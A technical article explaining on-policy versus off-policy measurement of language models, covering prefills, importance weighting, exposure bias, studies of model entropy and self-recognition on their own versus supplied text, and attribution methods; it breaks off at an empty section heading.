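# On-policy and off-policy measurement of language models: when results on supplied text describe what a model does

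## The two regimes and what each one estimates

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. In on-policy measurement, researchers give the model a prompt and examine what it writes. In off-policy measurement, they give it text from another source, such as a human-written dataset or another model, and examine how it processes that text. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy there is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, so the policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

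Much research on model behavior uses text that the models did not write. A test on such text measures how the model responds to it. Researchers need further evidence to determine whether the result also holds for text the model produces in use.

### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, the program appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, illustrate the loop with a flight-booking assistant whose one-line reply takes eleven passes. The sampling rule may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way each choice becomes part of the input to the next, and the probability of a whole response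 y to a prompt x is a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This process is called free generation, and one complete sample is called a rollout. Researchers sometimes use resampling, in which they cut a rollout at a chosen point and have the model continue from there many times, to estimate how the possible outcomes from that point are distributed.

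In teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the model a fixed text and records its prediction at each position. The next token always comes from the text, whatever the model predicted. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city", the model may put nearly all its probability on "Canberra" after "is", but it must then predict what comes after "Sydney". Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge fixed corpus, works this way, and so does later fine-tuning on example answers. The reinforcement-learning stage that usually follows instead maximises a reward over the model's own generations, as Amo Alonso and Pavone describe it.

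A prefill mixes the two. It is text that someone places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a user asks for a favourite colour and the developer starts the reply with a sentence that breaks off at "it would be green because". The model generates the rest freely, but the developer chose green. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where a prefill can go: the reasoning that some models write before they answer, the opening words of the answer, and an earlier turn of the conversation. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and its successors do not support prefills, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog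 from the software vendor Agno.

### What researchers record

While a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. Researchers often report a probe's quality as an AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends on the set of examples, so the same probe can have a different AUC on supplied sentences than on sentences the model wrote.

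Output entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An entropy of zero means the model is certain of the next token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give 0.36 nats, while an even three-way split gives 1.10. Attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A reward model is trained to score responses, and developers use its scores to select another model's outputs or to train that model.

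### Two averages and the gap between them

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives the two regimes a formal definition. Let ρ be a distribution over prompts, and let ℓ(x, y) be a loss, for instance 1 when response y to prompt x is harmful and 0 when it is not. The two risks are

R_on = average of ℓ(x, y), with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x),

R_off = average of ℓ(x, y), with x drawn from ρ and y from q(· | x),

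where q is the fixed distribution from which the dataset's responses come. The prompts are the same in both, so any difference comes from the responses.

In this version the loss depends only on the prompt and the response, so R_off is a property of the dataset and stays the same whichever model is under test. A measurement on supplied text measures a model only when the loss includes something the model computes as it reads, such as the probability it gives to the text or the output of a probe on its activations. The same formulas apply in that case, as long as the model stays fixed while the source of the text varies. However, Razeghi points out that a static corpus cannot in general show how often a model asks for clarification instead of answering, or anything in a long conversation that depends on the model's own earlier turns.

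How far apart can the two risks be? The answer depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and L. Divide the possible responses into those that are more common from the model than in the dataset and those that are less common. The model's surplus over the dataset on the one group adds up to TV, and its shortfall on the other adds up to TV as well, because both distributions sum to 1. R_on exceeds R_off by the most when every surplus response has loss L and every shortfall response has loss 0, and the difference is then L·TV. Swapping the losses gives the same figure with the opposite sign. So

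|R_on − R_off| ≤ L·TV.

Razeghi states the bound as 2L·TV. The proof divides the loss by L and then applies a result about all functions between −1 and 1, whose averages under two distributions can differ by as much as 2·TV. A difference that large requires a function that falls to −1 somewhere, which a nonnegative loss never does. The factor of 2 is therefore correct but loose for such losses, and it is tight only when the loss can range from −L to L.

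In a simple example, a model answers a prompt with A, B or C, and only C is harmful. The dataset contains equal numbers of each answer.

| Answer | Model, π | Dataset, q | Loss | Ratio π/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0 | 2.70 |
| B | 0.09 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.01 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.03 |

The on-policy risk is 0.01 and the off-policy risk is 0.33. The gap of 0.32 is well below the bound given by the total variation distance, which is ½ × (0.567 + 0.243 + 0.323), or about 0.57. With the factor of 2, the bound would be 1.13, which adds no constraint because two risks between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. If B were also harmful, the risks would be 0.10 and 0.67, and the gap would equal the bound of 0.57.

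A small distance between the model's and the dataset's response distributions guarantees similar test results on both, but the results can also be similar when the distance is large. A model and a dataset will hardly ever produce the same 200-token answer, so the distance for real text is close to 1 and the bound permits almost any gap in results. The gap may still be zero. If the model refuses a tenth of the prompts and a tenth of the dataset's responses are refusals, a loss that counts refusals is the same under both, even if no two responses match. Similarly, Razeghi's proposition states that the risks agree for every possible loss only when the two response distributions coincide, though they may agree for a particular loss when the distributions differ. Finding out whether a given test on supplied text carries over to the model's own responses therefore requires running the test on both.

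### Importance weights

A researcher who knows both π and q can correct the dataset average by importance weighting, which multiplies each item's loss by π(y | x)/q(y | x) so that responses the dataset over-represents count for less. In the three-answer case, C has a ratio of 0.03 and makes up a third of the items, so the weighted average is 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01, which is the on-policy risk. The weighted estimate is also more precise here than direct sampling. Its standard error is about 0.0008 with 300 answers drawn at random from the dataset, against about 0.006 with 300 of the model's own answers, because C appears about 100 times among the dataset answers and about three times among the model's.

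The method requires q to give some probability to everything π can produce, a condition stated in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026). If a dataset had no C answers, the estimate would be zero whatever the weights. The researcher must also know the value of q. In the training systems that Han and Hu describe, the software that generated the text reports the probabilities it used, but human-written text comes with no such record.

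The biggest problem is length. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its per-token ratios. If each is 0.9, the product over 200 tokens is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if each is 1.1, it is about 2 × 10⁸. Most responses then have almost no weight, and a handful determine the average. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training with off-policy text, states that the variance grows exponentially with length. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that when the logarithm of the ratio stays near its average, roughly exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/q) over the model's own responses. In the three-answer case, D is 0.74 and exp(D) is about 2. If a model differs from its source by 0.1 nats per token, D reaches 20 after 200 tokens, and exp(20) is nearly 500 million.

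Some training methods avoid the long product by weighting each token by its own ratio, but this introduces bias. As Han and Hu explain, such weights correct for how each token was chosen but not for the text before it, which still comes from the other policy. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. This corrects exactly for the preceding text and avoids the variance that the ratios of later tokens would add, but late in a long response it is still a long product. For texts of ordinary length, sampling from the model is therefore usually the practical way to estimate an on-policy average.

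### Exposure bias

The preceding text matters because a model's errors can cause further errors. During generation, one odd token makes the context slightly unlike the training data, which makes the next prediction slightly worse, and the text moves further from what the model was trained on. This cannot happen under teacher forcing, because the model predicts each token from the supplied text rather than from its own earlier output. The mismatch between training on correct contexts and generating from the model's own output is called exposure bias.

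*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error in free generation using a result from imitation learning, the study of systems that copy an expert. If the average error per step on supplied contexts is ε, the total excess error over T steps of free generation lies between Tε, when errors do not build up, and T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the range is 0.5 to 250, so long outputs can't be judged well from ε alone. Perplexity, the standard score for language models on held-out text, is a transformation of this per-step error. When Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a small model, continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia to up to 512 tokens, error grew almost with the square of the length. It exceeded the no-build-up figure by about 61% with greedy decoding and 39% with plain random sampling. However, they used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in for the ideal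 author, and a model of that generation is a poor guide to current ones.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that pairs words with integers and asked them, turn after turn, to add the value of a named word to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, they replaced the history with one in which a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. With more errors in the history, accuracy at that turn dropped, and larger size did not prevent it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment uses off-policy text to explain an on-policy failure. The altered histories isolate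 the effect of past mistakes, but measuring how often a model produces such a history itself requires ordinary rollouts.

Papers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in general. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats it as a question of how well a model generalizes to contexts it didn't train on, which would make its size depend on the model and the task. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared a small model with the larger one it was trained to imitate, and found that the gap between the divergence accumulated on self-written text and the divergence on supplied text widened as responses grew longer. *S²LMR* (2026), by contrast, studied a system that retrieves supporting passages one after another, and found no benefit from training it on its own predicted passages, the obvious remedy for exposure bias. At the training length, the versions trained with and without predicted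 passages were within 0.04 of each other on an exact-match score, and on longer inputs the version trained on predictions deteriorated faster. One reason the paper gives is that correct passages outscored the distractors by a wide margin, so small disturbances earlier in the chain rarely changed which passage the system chose.

The mismatch also remains when a small model is trained on its own text under a larger model's supervision, because the larger model then has to evaluate text unlike its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) measured the larger model's predictions on both kinds of context and found that they diverged increasingly as the text got longer.

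### How text comes to be off-policy

Text is most clearly off-policy when a person or a different model wrote it. But a model's own words can be off-policy too, if it wrote them in another context. For example, a reply it wrote under an instruction to play a pirate is off-policy once that instruction is removed. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that a model's output entropy was lowest when it read text under the same persona it had used to write it.

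An edited rollout is only partly on-policy. If a researcher changes one sentence in the middle, everything before it is still on-policy, the new sentence is not, and any text kept from after it was written in a different context. Selecting samples can also distort an average, even if the model wrote all of them. Suppose someone draws ten thousand answers from the three-answer model above and keeps only the hundred or so that are C. Each answer is on-policy by origin, because the model wrote it in the right context. But an average over the collection is not an on-policy average, because it includes only a response that the model gives once in a hundred times.

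Even text that a model generates during its own training may not be exactly on-policy. Training systems often generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and Han and Hu note that the two can assign different token probabilities from identical model weights.

### Why researchers supply the text, and what can go wrong

Researchers most often use supplied text because it is faster. A model must generate a 500-token response one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all 500 tokens in an existing response in a single forward pass. Another reason is that supplied text can come with known labels. Whoever builds a dataset of true and false statements fixes the labels in advance, whereas a judge must label each statement the model generates, and judges make mistakes.

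Supplied text may be the only way to study rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 100,000 responses, a researcher needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Wang and colleagues found it hard to obtain examples of severe misalignment (behaviour that gravely violates what developers intend) that the tested model had written itself. Supplied text also lets researchers give several models identical input, and some comparisons do this deliberately. If each model wrote its own text, a difference in their activations could come from the models or from the words.

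None of these reasons bears on whether the result describes the model's behaviour. It may not, either because the text is untypical of the model or because the quantity measured is not the one of interest. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model names the wrong capital for Australia, and records whether "Canberra" gets a higher probability than "Sydney" after the words "The capital of Australia is". If the model would normally open its answer differently, the text is untypical, and sampling the opening from the model fixes that. If the model often declines to answer, or names Melbourne, comparing the two cities misses those replies, even after an opening the model wrote itself. Text the model did not write can also be the right text to use, as when the question is whether a reward model ranks two particular answers correctly.

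## How models process their own text and other text

A language model performs the same computation on the same tokens in the same context, regardless of who wrote them. So any difference in how it processes its own text and other text must come from the wording or the text's position in the conversation. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared output entropy on the two kinds of text to test whether there is a difference, then looked for its cause in the model's activations.

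### The gap in output entropy

Five instruction-tuned models, which are models trained after pretraining to act as chat assistants, each answered 20 open-ended prompts, such as "What is dark matter?" Each model then read the answers of all five, and every model had its lowest output entropy on its own answers. At around 70 billion parameters, a model's entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on its own answers than on the others'. The prompts and the chat format were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the content and wording of the answers.

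The difference is much larger elsewhere in the paper, where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat output and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 1.74 nats corresponds to an even choice among nearly six tokens, while at 0.02 nats the next token is almost certain. But web text differs from chat output in format and genre as well as in authorship. A model trained to write assistant replies would probably be more certain about another model's replies than about web pages.

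The matched comparison is therefore the better estimate of authorship's effect, which is modest. A gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats multiplies the effective number of choices by about 1.1 to 1.5. The abstract's three- to fourfold difference is compatible with a gap this small because entropy is so low on a model's own text. For example, 0.35 nats is 3.5 times 0.10 nats, but the gap is only 0.25 nats.

The gap also depends on the model. It was near zero at 2 billion parameters and absent in base models, which have only been pretrained. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from successive training stages, it appeared with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and spread with the later stages. It was strongest in the assistant role. Asvin G. and Lindsey find it surprising that supervised fine-tuning is enough, since that stage trains the model on supplied answers rather than its own.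 They suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more confident about assistant replies, so its replies contain more tokens to which it gave high probability, and those tokens lower its entropy further.

### Surprise as a cause of entropy

This explanation requires that expected tokens lower a model's entropy, and Asvin G. and Lindsey tested directly whether they do. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. When a model samples from its unmodified distribution, the average surprise of the next token equals the entropy H of that distribution. Text from another source usually has a higher average surprise, because its author makes choices that the model gives low probability.

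To see how Llama-3.1-70B represents entropy and surprise, researchers sorted its activations into bins by each quantity and averaged the activations in each bin. As the quantity rises, the averages trace a curve through activation space. When only the source of the assistant turns changed, the curves for the model's own text and for other text lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A linear readout of surprise fitted on supplied replies would therefore probably miss most of the variation in surprise on the model's own replies. This result does not establish whether probes for other properties lose accuracy in the same way.

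A wider comparison included the base model. On web text, the instruction-tuned model's directions stayed fairly close to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of eight quantities (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). On the instruction-tuned model's own chat output, all eight similarities to the base model were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. The internal arrangement of the averages stayed similar for six of the eight quantities, so the model seems to use much the same structure in a new position. However, the chat output differs from the web text in both format and authorship, so this comparison can't show which of the two moved the directions.

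The next experiment measured how a single token changes entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context in which the model's next-token distribution had entropy H, appended one token of surprise S, and recorded the new entropy. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens and fitted a line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here ΔH is the change in entropy, a measures how strongly entropy responds to a token that is more surprising than expected, and β is the change that occurs even when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. If H is 0.8 nats and the appended token has a probability of 0.2, then S is about 1.6 nats and (S − H)/H is about 1. With illustrative values of a = 0.3 and β = 0, entropy rises by about 30%, to 1.04 nats. If β is −0.5 instead, entropy falls by about 20%, to 0.64 nats, even though the token is more surprising than expected.

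The fitted value of a was similar in three settings: the instruction-tuned model at the end of a chat prompt, the same model on web text without chat formatting, and the base model on web text. β was close to zero in both web settings and strongly negative in chat.

The formula also accounts for how entropy changes over a longer text. If a model samples from its unmodified distribution, S equals H on average, so the first term averages to zero and β alone determines the trend. With β near zero, the base model's entropy should stay level as it writes, and it did. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, S fell below H on average and the base model's entropy declined over the text. So even a base model becomes more certain when it reads text made of tokens it expected. The additional drop in chat is harder to interpret because the chat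 measurements come from the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. The first token of a reply may determine much of what follows, and entropy may not keep falling at that rate afterwards.

Appending a different token changes the text's meaning as well as its surprise, so Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed and changed the model's activations, a method known as steering. Output entropy rose when they moved activations in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers towards the averages for high surprise, and fell when they moved them towards the averages for low surprise. The representation of surprise therefore affects output entropy.

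Steering the representation of entropy itself across its whole range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, moved output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. The slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, whereas a representation that controlled entropy would give a slope near 1. The comparison is not perfectly even, because this test covered only layers 4 to 20, though the researchers also applied a stronger push. The activations evidently contain a good record of the model's uncertainty, but that record has little influence on the uncertainty.

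### Prefills that depart from a planned topic

A model can be uncertain about the topic of its reply as well as about single tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one that fixed it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). Across 50 replies to each open prompt, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose its most common topic more often and named fewer topics than the base model did, in all eight domains. Asvin G. and Lindsey infer that the instruct model commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

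They then took the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after each prompt in the pair. These words are on-policy after the specific prompt but off-policy after the open one, where the model would probably have chosen another food. In the instruction-tuned model, entropy over the rest of the reply was higher off-policy in all eight domains. (One sentence in the body of the paper gives the opposite direction, but the figure, abstract and discussion all match the result given here.) The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because for that model the prefill mainly narrowed down the open prompt.

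The prefilled words are identical in the two conditions, so differences in style between authors can't explain the result. The prompts do differ, and an open prompt could leave more room for variation throughout the reply, but the base model's reversal counts against that explanation. A violated plan could explain the rise in entropy, but "haggis" is also a surprising word after "Think of a food", and surprise might raise entropy even if the model doesn't compare the prefill with a plan. In either case, a prefill can change a model's uncertainty about the text it goes on to write.

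### How a model reports a prefill

Asvin G. and Lindsey found better evidence of a stored plan when they asked the model about prefills. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its reply, and instructed it to answer the question and then give a verdict. To find what the verdict depended on, they edited the model's cache, which stores each layer's keys and values for every token. The model uses these to retrieve information about earlier tokens as it processes later ones. They replaced the stored entries for the user's prompt with entries from the paired prompt and left the visible text unchanged.

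In one version, the model had answered an open prompt freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the entries from the specific prompt, so that the stored topic no longer matched the reply. In all eight domains, at least one timing of the swap made the model report a prefill. In the other version, the model had received a prefill on a topic it hadn't chosen, and the swap made the stored topic match the prefill. They ran this version in the five domains where the model reliably noticed short prefills. The swap lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

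The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, just as the model began to analyse it. The model therefore compares topic and reply when it gives its verdict, not while it writes the reply. To check whether surprise was involved, the researchers split the effect of the swap into a part within the directions for entropy and surprise and a part outside them. Only the part outside them changed the verdict, and it reproduced the whole effect. In this task, the explicit report and the change in output entropy have different mechanisms.

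The model's stated reasons for a verdict are a poor guide to how it reached that verdict. In one transcript, the model correctly reports a prefill and gives as its reason that the opening was "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. But the swaps reversed verdicts without changing a word of the reply, so the match between the stored topic and the reply can decide the verdict regardless of style.

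Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had found something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. He asked a model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident. It gave this answer less often when he added the activation pattern for the prefilled word to the model's activations on the earlier sentence. As a control for general interference, he also added the pattern for a random other word. Adding the right pattern only after the prefill had no similar effect. As in the cache experiment, the model's answer depends on a record from before the prefill. Wang and colleagues found that several frontier models detect at least some prefills, but did not trace the mechanism.

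### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Most earlier research on self-recognition asked models the simpler question of whether they had written a given passage, and the results conflict. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), which reviews this literature, Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models could pick out their own summaries without special training. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in ten models, which tended to choose whichever answer seemed best.

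*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) explains part of the disagreement. The model at first seemed able to distinguish its own text from both human text and other models' text. But its answers were often longer than the others, and when the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it lost most of its ability to tell its own text from other models'. It could still distinguish its text from human writing. When it saw one text at a time, it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human text in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 49% to 50% for the base model and 50% by chance.

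More recent models have not done clearly better. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten of them and found accuracy close to chance when they had to name the author of a text. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found balanced accuracies of 49% to 58% when five models judged whether they had written a piece of code. Much of the variation came from how readily each model claimed authorship. GPT-5 never did so in 1,668 items, while Grok and Gemini did so for 58% to 97% of items. If a model always answers "no", its answers don't show whether its activations differ between its own text and other text, so these failures do not contradict the entropy results.

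### Recognition or likelihood

Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the entropy gap as implicit recognition. A simpler explanation is that a model's own text is likely under that model, and likely text leads to contexts in which the model is confident. Suppose a model begins its answers with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time, and its entropy is 0.1 nats after A and 1.5 nats after B. Its average entropy is 0.24 nats on its own text and 0.80 nats on text from a source that uses the openings equally often. This gap of 0.56 nats arises even though nothing in the model represents who wrote the text.

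The base models are the main control. They also give their own samples a high probability but don't show the gap, so the gap doesn't follow automatically from likelihood, and post-training must contribute something. That contribution could be greater confidence in the sort of reply the model has learned to write, which is also the first step in the cascade the researchers propose. The control therefore leaves open whether the model detects that it wrote the text or only how expected the text is. The steering results favour the second possibility, since the only representation they causally link to output entropy is one of surprise.

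A model's claims of authorship often do not follow likelihood, which suggests that self-recognition in general does not depend on likelihood alone. Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprise, would have been a good guide to authorship, but their model's judgments correlated with it only weakly and often in the wrong direction. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion study of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, found that the model's entropy was very low on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet the model almost never claimed to have written them. It claimed summaries by the base model about as confidently as its own.

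Likelihood also depends on the context. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared human summaries of news articles with summaries by each of four small models. When the model under test could read the original prompt, its perplexity separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.97. Without the prompt, the AUC fell to between 0.32 and 0.52, which is chance or worse. A summary contains names and facts that are hard to predict without the article, whoever wrote it. A probe on the model's activations still reached at least 0.98 without the prompt, so the activations contain information about authorship that perplexity does not capture. However, the alternative author was always human, and the probe may have learned to detect machine writing in general.

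A model's explicit claims about authorship can depend on entropy. In G.'s study, the user's message contained the summary to be judged, and steering along a direction related to entropy moved the model from claiming nearly every summary as its own, including those written by humans, to disclaiming nearly all of them. Most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text. The finding that explicit reports do not depend on entropy or surprise therefore holds for prefills in the model's own turn, but may not hold for other questions about authorship.

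If a model is more uncertain on supplied text and represents surprise in different directions there, results from that text may not transfer to text the model generates, whether the cause is authorship or likelihood. For measurement, the dispute over the word "recognition" therefore matters mainly when choosing a remedy. If likelihood is the cause, a researcher could reduce the problem by choosing supplied text to which the model assigns high probability, but text that only resembles the model's own would not be enough if the model detected authorship in some other way.

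### Evidence from newer models

Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier. They did not test agents, whose context alternates between the model's own text and outside material such as tool outputs and files. The closest checks on newer models come from studies with other aims.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked how well models imitate human speakers. They took conversations from five collections, had each model write the next human turn, and measured the model's perplexity on its own version and on the one the person actually wrote. Both versions followed the same context, which removes the genre difference that complicates the web-text comparison.

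| Model | Perplexity on human Reddit text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-24B, instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 |

Across the six pairs of models and five collections, the post-trained version had a lower perplexity on its own text than on human text in 27 of 30 cases, while the base version did in only 4. This supports the claim that post-training creates the difference, and extends it to the Qwen3 family. The size of the difference varies a great deal, as the Mistral rows show. These figures do not replicate the entropy gap between models, because the comparison text was all written by people. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicted a text, not how certain it was, and a model can be confident but wrong.

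Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied 25 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B. To separate a text's role from its authorship, they placed the same message in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt. In 13 models, activations for the assistant version were clearly distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 could also report which messages were their own, meaning those in the assistant's turn. None of the 12 models without the internal distinction could do so. In the seven that could, moving a message from the user's turn or system prompt to the assistant's turn changed next-token predictions about five times as much as moving it between user and system (the median ratio was 5.1). In the 12 models without the distinction, the ratio was 0.46.

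The researchers then edited eight directions per layer in six of the seven models. When they gave assistant messages the values of user messages, the share that each model claimed as its own fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made every model claim user messages more often, though some only slightly.

The messages in these tests did not have to come from the model, so the distinction depends on the turn's role label rather than on who wrote the text. This fits the finding that the entropy effect is strongest in the assistant role. It also shows that in about half of current open models, the same supplied text can give different results depending on which turn a researcher places it in. The role label also suggests why prefills work. A prefill has the same label as the model's own output, so a model can detect it only from other evidence, such as a mismatch with the topic it had planned.

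## Attributing an output to the prompt or to earlier output

Attribution scores are harder to interpret for a language model than for a classifier because each token a language model generates becomes input for the tokens that follow. Suppose a model invents a date in a summary. The words just before the date may explain it well, but the model wrote those words too. Finding what in the source document led to the date requires a different calculation.

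### Integrated Gradients

A common attribution method is Integrated Gradients. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, which describes the model only near the actual input. Integrated Gradients instead compares the input x with a baseline x′ that carries no information. For a language model, x consists of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and the baseline may set them all to zero. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

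Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the score to explain, such as the log-probability of a token, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If f is smooth enough, the attributions add up to the whole change in the score, a property called completeness:

Σ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

For example, let f be the product x₁x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient for x₁ rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5, so A₁ = 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, so A₂ = 3 × 1 = 3. They add up to 6, the value of f at the input. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the endpoint would give 6 for each, or 12 in total. Researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, so completeness holds only approximately.

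### Five choices behind an attribution score

Completeness fixes what the scores add up to, but that total depends on the choice of f and on which tokens the baseline blanks out. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until a researcher specifies five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

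- the score, which is the number to explain, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability);
- the conditioning, meaning whatever stays at its actual value and cannot receive credit;
- the output, which may be one token or a whole passage;
- the process by which the model generates text, such as writing from left to right;
- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive credit.

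Nguyen describes three settings for models that write from left to right.

| Setting | Score | What stays fixed | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of one token | Nothing | Prompt and earlier output |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of one token | Earlier output | Prompt |
| Span-level | Log-probability of a whole passage | The passage | Prompt |

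In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". In the local setting, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the model still reads the French words, but they cannot receive credit, and most of the credit goes to "black". The span-level setting divides credit for the whole French sentence among the words of the prompt.

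Concluding from the local calculation that the prompt hardly mattered is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In the case of the invented date, this mistake could lead a developer to change how the model generates text when the problem is a passage in the source document.

### How much credit the model's own words receive

To measure the size of the problem, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset using greedy decoding, with up to 16 tokens per answer. In the local setting, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, especially the beginning-of-text token, which receives attribution even though it carries no content.

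Excluding the model's own tokens from attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. Changing the score had an effect of similar size. Correlations between rankings based on the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same token ranged from 0.47 to 0.62.

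The 29% figure comes from short factual answers, one model and one method, and the balance between the prompt and earlier output can shift over a longer reply. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed pieces of the prompt and of earlier reasoning and measured how much less likely later pieces became. Across four reasoning models, the prompt was relatively important at the start, then less important, then more important again about 50% to 80% of the way through the reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer.

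Nguyen also tested whether the attribution scores sum to the change in the model's score between the baseline and the input. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects a few of many sub-networks for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the selection changes abruptly, and gradients do not capture these jumps. The median error was 56% of the change in score with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the selection fixed to the one the model had made for the real input, the error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

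The attribution scores still ranked tokens in a useful order, even though they did not add up. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how quickly the target token's score drops, and an insertion test restores them and measures how quickly it rises. With the routing left to vary, the rankings beat random orders for 91% of the target tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test, though beating a random order is a low standard. The completeness error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

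### Direct effects and effects through earlier tokens

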